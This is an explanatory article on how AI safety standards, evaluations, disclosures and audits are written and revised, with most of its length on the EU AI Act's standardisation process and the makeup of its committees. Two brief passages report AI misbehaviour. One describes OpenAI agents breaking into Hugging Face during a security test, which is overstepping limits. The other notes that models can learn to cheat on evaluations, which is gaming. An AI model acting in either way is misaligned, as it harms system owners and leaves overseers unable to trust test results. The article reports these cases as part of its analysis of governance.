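# Multi-stakeholder standard-setting for AI safety: how evaluation, disclosure and audit requirements could be written and revised

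## What safety standards, evaluations, disclosures and audits are

Safety standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are written specifications of what a developer must do, measure or report to keep its systems from causing serious harm. In multi-stakeholder standard-setting, developers, governments, researchers and civil society groups write these specifications together and revise them as the technology changes. Engineers have set standards by committee for more than a century. Two global standards organisations, ISO and IEC, set up the main international committee for AI in 2017. Standard-setting has become more important since then because lawmakers in the European Union and the United States now require some developers to test their models and publish results, but mostly do not specify how. These requirements apply chiefly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable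 general-purpose models. Lawmakers define this group by computing power, revenue or both.

### Standards and their neighbours

A standard is a written, repeatable specification that binds a company only if a law, contract or regulator requires compliance. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) gives ISO and IEC's narrower definition of an international standard as a document produced by consensus, approved by a recognised body and reviewed every few years. Consensus here means general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without sustained opposition from an important interest. A standards body is an organisation that writes and maintains standards through a defined procedure of this sort.

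A law is binding because a legislature enacted it, but it often leaves technical details to standards. *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) gives the example of Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, but doesn't include any such protocols. A guideline offers advice that a reader may follow in part, so nobody can fail it. Some international standards are also guidelines. ISO 31000 on risk management and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI, consist of recommendations, so organisations can't be certified against them. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Somebody else has to decide which score is acceptable and what happens when a model exceeds it.

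A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will identify and limit severe risks from its models. The developer writes and interprets the framework, and can rewrite it. Such frameworks became more common after an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The summit agreement, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), lists sixteen companies that promised to publish one, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics and the Chinese developer Zhipu. They also promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, to explain how they chose them, and not to develop or deploy a model they could not keep below them. The commitments are voluntary, and each company may change its approach if it publishes its reasons.

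### Four kinds of standard

A management-system standard specifies how an organisation runs itself, including who is responsible, what staff document and how managers review the work. ISO/IEC 42001 is the one for AI, and a company can be certified against it. A process standard specifies the steps of a single activity, as ISO/IEC 23894 does for managing risk. A company could follow both and still release a dangerous model, because neither limits what the model may do.

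Limits belong to performance standards, which state a required result and leave the method open. Ziosi and colleagues cite aviation's requirement that catastrophic failures occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of operation for one aircraft. AI has no limit this precise. Yoo's example is IEEE 2846-2022, a standard for automated driving from the engineering association IEEE. It covers seven common traffic scenarios and lists twenty-three attributes that an inspector can verify in advance, plus six that only real-world validation can demonstrate. It is a modest performance standard, because it fixes the assumptions that a vehicle's safety model must make about other road users but sets no maximum accident rate.

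A measurement standard specifies how to obtain a number, so that two laboratories testing the same model get comparable results. For frontier models, the closest equivalent is voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST, AI 800-3 argues that results are sounder when evaluators analyse them with an explicit statistical model. A newer draft, SP 2400-801, covers the evaluation of uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. Any limit on how much a model may help with cyberattacks or biological weapons would have to rest on work like this. Until evaluators agree how to measure uplift, each company can choose what counts towards a limit on it.

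### Company frameworks beside international standards

Ziosi and colleagues compare the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with the ISO and IEC risk-management standards, step by step. The first difference is in how an organisation decides that a risk is too great. Under the standards, it decides how to measure consequences and likelihood, and bases its criteria on them. The companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of model performance that trigger particular safeguards. They usually define a threshold by describing a catastrophe, and seldom explain why they drew the line there. Anthropic explains more than most, since it models its levels loosely on US biosafety rules for handling dangerous organisms. Even so, a reader cannot tell whether a given level in cybersecurity represents the same amount of risk as the same level in biology.

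The standards also prescribe a procedure for finding risks, including checks for gaps in knowledge, whereas the frameworks tend to start from a short list of risks, such as chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI's framework covers a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. These criteria keep the work manageable, but they seem to exclude harms that build up slowly or that nobody yet knows how to measure.

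At the next step, analysis, the companies rely heavily on model evaluations, and Ziosi and colleagues find it generally unclear how they get from a test score to a judgement about likelihood and severity. The vocabulary adds to the confusion, because "risk evaluation" in the ISO standards means comparing an analysis with the criteria, while an "evaluation" in a company framework is a test. On several points, however, the frameworks are ahead of the general standards. Microsoft saves effort by looking first for leading indicators of a dangerous capability and running deeper tests only if it finds them, an approach the general standards lack. Meta ties its thresholds to three outcomes: stop development, do not release, or release. Some companies also provide for incident reporting and for stress-testing by outsiders, which risk-management standards rarely cover.

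The comparison is based on published documents, and Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have fuller reasoning internally. That caution is fair, but outsiders cannot contest reasons that a company has not published. Ziosi and colleagues sensibly recommend combining the discipline of the standards with the specific triggers and safeguards of the frameworks, but they do not specify who would do this.

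### From a public goal to an audit

A developer might announce that its new model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. The public goal behind this claim is that releasing a model should not make damaging attacks more common. A goal becomes binding only when someone turns it into a requirement, which is a duty that a named party must meet, such as testing for dangerous cyber capabilities before release.

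The developer then needs a standard that defines what counts as meeting the duty. The standard specifies which attacks are serious, what targets the model faces, what tools it receives, how many attempts it gets, and what result would refute the claim. An evaluation is a structured test that staff run on a particular version of the model on a particular date. Disclosure is the information the developer must then give to the public, a regulator or an auditor. According to Yoo, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires summaries of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk.

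An audit is an independent examination of a company's systems, records and practices against stated criteria, and it ends in a written opinion. An outside laboratory that repeats one cyber test is doing useful work, but its scope is much smaller than an audit's. External validation is the broader term for any outside check, from one repeated test to a full audit. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that audits are the focus of the voluntary accord that six companies reached with the White House in September 2026.

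Each link can become outdated while the others still hold. The goal may have been written with a human criminal using a chatbot in mind, and the danger may later come from AI agents themselves. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that a group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a repository of open-source code, during a security test. The requirement may apply only before public release, although Ziosi and colleagues note that a company's internal use of a model can also create severe risks.

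A standard becomes outdated when scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps, improves. A standard that assumes last year's scaffolding will understate what the same model can do today. Google tries to anticipate this by testing models with scaffolding. An evaluation loses its value once its tasks leak into training data, or once models learn to score well by cheating, a problem on which NIST's AI center has published research. A disclosure describes one version of a model and stays online after the developer has changed the model. An auditor can correctly certify that a company met criteria that no longer reflect the danger.

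Changing one part of a safety standard can require changes to other parts. If researchers devise a harder cyber test, the old threshold for concern may make no sense on the new scale, and someone with authority over the threshold has to change it too. In most current arrangements, different parties are responsible for the test and the threshold.

### Who holds the pen

A stakeholder is a person or organization that is affected by a standard or has knowledge needed to write it. Standard-setting is multi-stakeholder when different kinds of stakeholder take part in both the drafting and the decision, so that no one kind can decide the text alone. Many organizations use "multi-stakeholder" more loosely, for any process in which outsiders can comment.

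Under industry self-regulation, companies both draft and decide on the standards. One example is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its launch statement promised to consult civil society and governments, but consumer groups and university departments cannot join, because members must be firms that can show they are able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. The narrow membership has an advantage, since companies might be slower to share sensitive information with critics. In March 2025 the member firms agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* page.

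Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. According to 李, the plan includes support for third-party testing before release, rules for reporting incidents and a system for qualifying auditors. The planners had not settled who could join, or whether the authority would run tests itself. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that their model is FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. Unlike the planned authority, FINRA works under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which reviews its rules.

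In government rule-making, officials decide. NIST's AI center illustrates an agency's position, though it issues no binding rules. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA page updated in November 2026, traces the new vocabulary to an executive order of 29 September 2026. The center's tasks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include making voluntary testing agreements with developers, helping industry write voluntary standards, and resisting foreign regulation that the center considers burdensome, so the agency has an interest of its own in standard-setting.

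Public consultation gives outsiders less influence than a seat on the committee that drafts a standard. Anyone may comment on NIST's draft about uplift until 22 February 2027, and NIST will then decide what to keep. In a mixed committee, outsiders help write the draft. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the AI committee of two European standards bodies, brings in experts from companies, universities, public authorities and civil society, and national standards bodies vote on the result.

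Yoo favours flexible, voluntary processes open to many parties because he thinks they draw on more expertise than legislatures have and adapt faster. He concedes that they are vulnerable to industry capture, in which a rule-making body comes to favour the interests of those it is meant to constrain, but says government rules are too. He also argues that companies which build on a model, and are liable for the final product, will insist on reliable information from its developer. That works well for defects that customers notice. But a hospital shut down by a cyberattack may never have bought anything from the developer, and so can't put market pressure on it. This is probably the best reason to include people other than sellers and buyers in standard-setting.

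Six bodies account for much of the current activity. One of them, the network of government AI institutes, replaced "Safety Institutes" in its name with measurement, evaluation and science in December 2025. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists its ten members. The network has since finished its first best-practice guidance, which UK AISI (2026) describes as support for third-party evaluators.

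| Body | Who sits on it | What it issues |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | National standards bodies, through the experts they appoint | International AI standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | European national standards bodies and their experts, with some European interest groups | European AI standards, including those meant to support the AI Act |
| CAISSI (formerly CAISI), United States | Government staff at NIST | Voluntary guidance, draft practices, assessments of particular models |
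| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Technical reports and issue briefs; information-sharing among members |
| MLCommons | Companies, universities and non-profit organisations | Benchmarks, including AILuminate for safety |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US | Shared evaluation practices and lists of open questions |

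None of the six can order a developer to withhold a model. Their documents matter when a legislature, a regulator, a customer or the developer itself decides to rely on them, and that reliance makes the documents harder to change. Who should write these requirements, and how can the writers change them without losing rigour or the consent of the people affected?

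## How a privately written standard gains legal force

A judge can give a private standard legal force in one lawsuit, a customer in one contract, and a legislature for a whole market.

### Five routes to legal effect

The weakest route is evidence in court. When someone sues a company for negligence, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care. Either side can cite a published standard to show what careful companies do, though the judge may disagree. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although few tug companies supplied them. An AI developer that follows every current standard could likewise lose if a court finds the whole industry careless.

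A buyer can make a standard binding by writing it into a contract, so that a supplier that departs from it is in breach. Governments buy enough to influence a market this way, but the condition applies only to companies that want the contract, and usually only the buyer can enforce it.

A safe harbour is a statute that protects a company from certain legal claims if it has followed a recognised standard. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018, for example, gives companies a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if their security programmes reasonably conform to a framework such as NIST's or the ISO/IEC 27000 family.

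Under a presumption of conformity, authorities must treat a product that meets a named standard as meeting the law unless they can show otherwise. A broad safe harbour could protect a company more completely, since authorities can rebut a presumption. But the presumption usually matters more, because it applies to the conditions a product must meet to be sold at all.

Incorporation, in which the law names a standard and requires its use, is the strongest route. For example, EU chemicals law requires companies to use CEN's test methods to show that jewellery complies with its nickel rules. Incorporation also causes the most difficulty when technology changes. If a law names one edition of a standard, a better edition has no legal effect until lawmakers amend the reference.

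### The route under the EU AI Act

The AI Act relies on the presumption of conformity. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission traces this method to the "New Approach" of 1985. Since then, EU product laws have set "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The first AI Act standard to complete this process is EN 18286, on quality management.

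The process begins with a request from the Commission, which Article 40 obliges it to issue "without undue delay" after consulting member states and stakeholders (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 40*). The Commission sent its main request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, before the Act was final. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. *Standardised bias* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) reports that an updated draft of the request in January 2025 instructed the two bodies to gather expertise in fundamental rights and discouraged them from adopting ISO material that might conflict with the Act.

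JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, then drafts the text. Commission officials attend its meetings as observers and counsellors but do not write the text. Pouget writes in *Standard Setting* that the committee drafts by consensus, the draft goes to public enquiry, and consultants assess the text against the law. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

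Adoption by the standards bodies has no special legal effect. The Commission must first assess whether the standard reflects the Act, and can refuse to cite it. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard by publishing its reference in the Official Journal of the European Union, the EU's legal gazette, while the text stays with the standards bodies. EN 18286 took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. Citation creates a presumption of conformity only for the legal requirements a standard covers, so an annex maps the standard's clauses to the articles of the Act.

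According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standard specifies how organisations that provide AI systems should define, implement and maintain a quality management system. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it sets no limit on what an AI system may do. The current standards work does not cover frontier models. Article 40 also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but the Commission's FAQ describes those in preparation as specific to high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or education. Developers of general-purpose models instead have a voluntary code of practice, which does not carry the presumption of conformity.

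Article 41 provides a fallback called common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself. A recital of the Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls them "an exceptional fall back solution". The text on the European Commission's *Article 41* page sets two conditions, and both must hold:

- The Commission has requested a standard, and either no European standards body accepted the request, the standard missed its deadline, it deals insufficiently with fundamental rights, or it does not comply with the request.
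- The Official Journal contains no reference to a harmonised standard covering the requirements, and the Commission expects none within a reasonable period.

Before adopting a common specification, the Commission must consult the Act's advisory forum, and a committee of member-state representatives votes on the draft. Complying with the specification then gives a provider the same presumption of conformity as complying with a harmonised standard. However, a provider that uses another method must justify that its solution is at least equivalent. Article 40 imposes no such duty on providers that depart from a harmonised standard. If the Commission later cites a privately drafted harmonised standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the common specification.

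The Commission has been reluctant to use this power. MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* reports that officials told EU lawmakers the Commission was not considering common specifications, even though the standards were late.

### Why companies seldom refuse a voluntary standard

Providers do not have to follow a harmonised standard. Adam Leon Smith's *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* points out that a company may rely on another standard or on its own internal specification. Neither carries a presumption of conformity, so the company must persuade an authority that its method meets requirements such as an "appropriate level of accuracy". If a competitor has followed the harmonised standard, the authority has to prove that the competitor does not comply.

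Certification to the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 is not enough to show compliance with the EU AI Act. Its goals and definitions do not match those of the Act, so the Commission asked for a new European standard on quality management. For some biometric systems, Article 43 lets a provider assess its own system if it fully applies the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise, the provider must use an outside assessor.

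Gornet (2025), in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, concludes that standards of this kind are often mandatory in practice. The delay to the AI Act's standards supports her conclusion, because it would have mattered much less if they were optional in any ordinary sense. Bitkom's *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, a position paper from a German industry association, calls harmonised standards the cornerstone of compliance and asks for 24 more months before the high-risk requirements apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, acknowledges that the delayed standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Lawmakers had intended the whole Act to apply by August 2027, but it will now take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated after the amendment.

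### What the EU Court of Justice has held

The Court of Justice considered the legal status of harmonised standards in *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016). A builder had bought crushed rock for a youth centre in Dublin. The rock contained pyrite and swelled, cracking the floors and ceilings. The contract required rock that met the Irish version of a harmonised standard. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it had jurisdiction to interpret that standard.

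The Court of Justice held that it could interpret the standard, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference. CEN, which writes the standard, is a private body, but the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the process, and publication gives the standard legal effects. The Court also held that the standard did not bind the Irish court in deciding whether the supplier had broken its contract, and that the presumption attached to the standard did not settle whether the rock was of merchantable quality. An AI provider could therefore satisfy a regulator by following a harmonised standard and still lose a contract claim brought by a customer.

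*Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024) concerned a request by two non-profit organisations for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on the release of nickel. The Commission refused the request to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell such documents. The Court annulled the refusal. It reasoned that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that people must be able to find out what the law requires, and it found an "overriding public interest" in disclosure.

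Anyone who asks the Commission for a copy of a cited standard now has a strong legal argument for getting it, but the Court did not order the standards bodies to stop charging or decide whether copyright protects the texts. The ruling also does not open the drafting to outsiders, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in that process. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act implementation risks* (2024) lists the ruling among possible threats to the presumption of conformity. The concern is probably financial, since ISO and IEC may become less willing to let Europeans turn their texts into harmonised standards if citation leads to free copies.

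Judicial review remains incomplete. A national court can ask the Court of Justice to interpret a harmonised standard, and a party with standing can challenge the Commission's decision to cite it. But people affected by AI systems would have difficulty establishing standing. Someone whom a hiring system might reject next year, for example, would struggle to show that the citation of a technical document concerns her directly. Both rulings also strengthen an older objection that treating these standards as law means private committees are writing law.

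### The argument for delegation

The case for letting them do so has four premises:

1. Safety rules need technical detail.
2. Public authorities lack the knowledge or the speed to write it.
3. Experts outside government have both.
4. A suitable procedure can hold those experts to public ends.

If all four are true, legislators should set the goals and leave the details to outside experts. Davis and Schmidt write that this approach lets the law stay general and technologically neutral, gives companies legal certainty, and allows standards bodies to cooperate with their counterparts abroad.

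The AI Act leaves open value judgements as well as technical details. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, contrasts the Act with EU rules on watercraft, which specify maximum noise levels in decibels. A committee of engineers can work out how to measure a boat's noise once legislators have set the limit. The AI Act requires risks to be "acceptable" without giving a comparable limit, so someone has to decide what is acceptable, which means judging whose interests count and how much.

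The premise that public authorities lack the necessary knowledge is also less clearly true than it was in 1985. The British and American governments now have institutes that test frontier models, and the European Commission has its own research centre. Their staff may see more of different companies' models than any one company's engineers do. Authorities still depend on developers for information about how models are built and used, so the premise still holds for those details.

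The European evidence counts against the claim that standards are faster to produce than laws. The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021 (Gornet and Maxwell 2024, *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*), and the final law appeared 39 months later. EN 18286 took about 41 months from the Commission's request to citation. The comparison is a little unfair, because JTC 21 had several standards to write and the law changed while it worked. But the JRC, the Commission's research centre, found that drafting was slower than participants had expected and that agreeing on the scope of new work had strained the committees' decision-making. CEN and CENELEC eventually introduced exceptional measures to save time. According to the law firm CMS, critics objected that a smaller drafting group and compressed steps weakened consensus, which is one reason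 to use a standards body.

The experts in Galvagna's study knew how to specify tests and documentation, but they avoided deciding what the Act's vaguer terms require. Ansgar Koene, who represented the British Standards Institution in JTC 21, said that experts "dance around" the phrase "appropriate level of accuracy" because they feel they have no right to decide what it means. His colleague James Davenport gave the example of software that shortlists job applicants. The programmer needs to know whether the list should contain equal numbers of men and women or reflect the proportions among those who applied, and neither EU nor British law supplied an answer.

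Galvagna interviewed only a few people, before the Act was final. Gornet reaches a similar conclusion in later research that also includes interviews with JTC 21 experts. She finds that standards bodies avoid hard choices by keeping their texts general, so the main standard on trustworthiness may largely repeat the ethical principles and legal requirements it should make concrete. Davis and Schmidt add that the existing European documents on bias do not address the disagreement over what bias is.

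Defenders can reasonably describe the committees' silence about values as proper restraint. Koene's committee was writing procedures and documentation that would let public authorities check a system against limits those authorities had set. David Filip, who led an ISO working group on trustworthy AI, argued that experts must define a property such as robustness, and then agree how to measure it, before it makes sense for a law to require a particular level. But somebody must eventually set that level. If the legislature does not, a provider can follow the procedure carefully and still choose a level that suits it.

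An example from lift standards gives some support to the premise about procedure. Galvagna reports that a drafting group made up mainly of representatives from five large manufacturers chose a colour contrast for lift buttons that was too low for visually impaired people. The Commission caught the problem and declined to cite the standard, but only after the group had finished writing it. Checking an AI standard is harder, because no simple measurement shows whether a risk to privacy is acceptable. The consultants who help with the assessment have typically needed experience in the relevant industry, and Galvagna doubts that they would know enough about human rights law.

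### Yeung and Shaw's alternative

Karen Yeung, a legal scholar at the University of Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, propose dividing the work by subject. The existing bodies would keep standards that mainly help products work together or set minimum levels of health and safety protection, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The Commission would oversee common specifications where a product affects many groups in different settings, particularly where their interests conflict directly with the provider's or where the need for protection attracts significant political debate. Yeung and Shaw, who have taken part in AI standard-setting, argue that the present process lacks public scrutiny and lets well-resourced companies shape standards to suit themselves. When JTC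 21 was about to miss a deadline in August 2025, Yeung said the Commission should take the opportunity to issue common specifications through a more open process.

Defenders of the current system say it already has safeguards. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, credits the EU's standardisation rules with making harmonised standards legitimate and inclusive, although it accepts that delays have raised companies' costs. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) notes that ANEC, the European consumer body for standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. This shows that consumers had access to the drafting, but not how much they changed the standard. A quality management standard is also a fairly easy case, because it doesn't set how much harm is tolerable.

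A more serious objection is that moving the work to the Commission would not supply the missing knowledge. Officials would probably consult many of the same experts, and Article 41 guarantees consultation with an advisory forum but not public deliberation. Davis and Schmidt say it is easier to criticise the delegation than to find a solution within the framework the EU has chosen. Yeung and Shaw's proposal would also require a legal change to let the Commission choose its track at the outset, because Article 41 makes it wait for the standards bodies to fail. They acknowledge that someone still has to work out the criteria for sorting standards between the tracks.

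That sorting is hard for rules on frontier models. A rule against helping people make biological weapons provides a minimum level of safety, which is a reason to leave it to the standards bodies. It also sets the developer's interest in releasing a model against the interests of everyone who might be exposed to an attack, which is a reason to give it to the Commission. Yeung and Shaw are right that this conflict of interests should decide who sets the limit, but a technical committee could still specify how to measure the help a model gives, while a public authority decides how much help is too much. The authority would need a fixed deadline for reconsidering the limit after each change to the test. Galvagna suggests a similar combination, in which common specifications would cover what harmonised standards leave out.

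## Who takes part and whose interests are represented

European product committees have traditionally dealt with questions such as how strong a toy must be. Gornet and Maxwell point out that, before the AI Act, harmonised standards had never been used to show compliance with fundamental rights. Who sits on the committees and whom they represent therefore matters more.

### Representation, balance and capture

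Representation means that someone speaks for a group of stakeholders and answers to it. The group can tell its representative what to argue, hear what happened, and send somebody else next time. A trade union official is usually a representative in this sense. A professor who studies discrimination may be useful to the committee, but she usually isn't a representative, because no group appointed her to speak for it.

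A committee is balanced if no category of interest, such as producers or customers, has enough members to settle a question alone. A balanced committee can still leave affected groups unrepresented. For example, it can divide its seats evenly among producers, customers and academics and include nobody who speaks for the people a product might injure.

In 1971 the economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture, the tendency of rule-making bodies to favour those they are meant to constrain. He treated regulation as something that industries want and politicians supply. His argument relies on an imbalance that Mancur Olson had described a few years earlier. Suppose a strict rule would cost five companies €100 million each, while a lax rule would cost 400 million people €2 each. The public's total loss would be larger, but each company has good reason to pay staff to oppose the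 strict rule, while no member of the public would lose enough to justify paying to travel to the meeting.

Two legal scholars later described forms of capture that need no political bargain. Wendy Wagner's information capture occurs when companies supply so much technical material that only people paid to read it can follow the discussion. James Kwak's cultural capture occurs when officials come to share the outlook of the people they meet every week. Both seem likely in standards committees, where companies often provide the first draft and the same experts meet for years.

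Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the 2014 collection *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, warn against diagnosing capture too easily, because an industry may like a rule that is also good for the public. A critic who claims capture has to show that the rule departs from the public interest and that the industry caused the departure. A corporate majority on a committee is therefore a reason to look for capture, but not proof of it.

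### Attending, voting and drafting

EU law gives small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests a right to take part in European standard-setting. Each has one organisation that the EU funds to represent it, but these organisations cannot vote. National standards bodies vote, and each forms its position in a "mirror committee" of its own members.

Participants can hold a seat or a vote without drafting any text. Interviews in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 study of JTC 21 by a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, suggest that very few people do the drafting. An officer on a national AI committee said that about twenty people followed the work and at most five did the writing.

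| Participant | Attends JTC 21 | Votes on the standard | Drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| National standards body | Yes | Yes | Through the experts it appoints |
| Multinational company | Yes, through every national body it joins | No, but it helps to form several national positions | Yes, with experienced staff |
| Small company | Through its own national body | No, but it can help to form one national position | Rarely |
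| The four EU-funded organisations | Yes | No | Yes, as far as their staff have time |
| European Commission officials | Yes, as observers | No | No |
| Member of the public | No | No | No, but may comment during the public enquiry |

The first draft of a standard usually shapes the debate that follows. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the work often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change. Seven of the ISO/IEC standards that JTC 21 was considering had a named editor, and six of those editors worked for companies.

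The AI Act has its own consultative bodies, but taking part in them gives stakeholders less influence than a vote would. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, consultation through the AI Board and the Advisory Forum is not binding, which allows large corporations to dominate. The forum also started late. Its second meeting, recorded in the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, was on 16 November 2026, a month after the first harmonised standard under the Act took effect.

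### Counting the members of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and the committee's secretariat did not answer when Corporate Europe Observatory asked for one. The Observatory's researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added others named in members' posts and a few found through conference profiles. Of the 143 people they identified, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society.

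Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees among the members. More than half of the corporate members worked for European firms, but most of those firms had only one member.

In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission accepted that industry had a majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It added that civil society experts were clearly more numerous than in work on other safety laws. It said the register listed more than 200 experts, though there were no official figures on whom they worked for.

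The European Commission gave a different account in its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. It cited a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

The two counts may conflict less than they seem to, depending largely on how consultants are classified. Counting as few as seven of the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample as independents would eliminate the corporate majority. Outsiders cannot check how consultants were classified in the questionnaire, or how many members answered it, because the results are on an internal platform that requires a login.

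The LinkedIn count is also rough. It may overrepresent consultants, because advertising a seat on the committee helps them find clients and does much less for civil servants, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to suspect bias in who advertises their membership. If the committee had 200 experts, the share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% to 68%, depending on who the 57 members missing from the count were.

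Even a perfect count of participants would be a poor measure of influence. One expert described seeing people from seven countries raise their hands to make similar points, and later realising that they all had the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. Heads of delegation must present the position their national committee agreed, so this did not give Microsoft three votes. But another expert said a delegate can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object, or support a proposal without much conviction.

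Counting participants can also overstate what companies achieve. According to an expert who sat on both the European and the international committee, large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as its quality management standard, but failed. The committee agreed instead to go through the text line by line and depart from it wherever the AI Act required. The dispute still caused a delay of more than a year, and some interviewees suspected that companies wanted the delay.

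The argument over the meaning of "risk" is probably the best evidence that the choice of committee affects the content of a standard. ISO/IEC's definition would have let a company balance risks to people's rights against its own opportunities and profits. The same expert said that nobody had challenged it in the international committee, where large companies are more dominant, until the question came up in JTC 21. JTC 21's wider membership may explain the change, but so may the AI Act, which gave the committee a legal text to compare the definition with.

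### Barriers to taking part

Participants describe time more vividly than any other barrier. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) said that attending meetings and consolidating her members' feedback was a full-time job. Someone from another non-profit organisation waited nine months for access to documents, while some other participants had worked on standards for twenty years. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, agreed that large corporations usually have more resources, even when non-profit groups mobilise everything they can.

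Experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels, and national bodies charge membership fees. The EU covers part of these costs for the four organisations it recognises. According to the European Commission, the consumer body ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year on average, the environmental body ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000. Small Business Standards (SBS) received €1.65 million. These sums have to cover every field of standardisation, from lifts to chemicals. ECOS seems only to monitor the AI work.

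Confidentiality weakens representation in a more basic way. CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal the identity or affiliation of others who attended, unless official minutes include the information or the people concerned consent. Working documents must stay within the participating bodies. The non-profit expert said the rules were so broad that they prevented discussion of who was on the committee. Representatives who can't show their members the draft, or tell them who opposed a change, can hardly take instructions from them.

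The process is also complicated because much of the argument takes place outside JTC 21, at the international level. More than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 closely resembled ISO/IEC texts. The four organisations have no automatic right to attend the international committee, and Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said attending would require them to double their resources. The Commission's 2025 evaluation of the system found similar problems, including long procedures, costs and a lack of skills in standardisation.

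Despite these barriers, some outsiders hold positions of responsibility. SBS convenes the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. Convenors have considerable power because they judge whether the group has reached consensus.

But a place on the committee is less useful if the committee avoids the question a participant came to address. In her interviews, Galvagna found JTC 21 experts reluctant to decide what counts as acceptable. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which published her study, suggested that a proposed AI benchmarking institute could take up questions the committee avoids or answers inadequately.

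### The Ombudsman's inquiry

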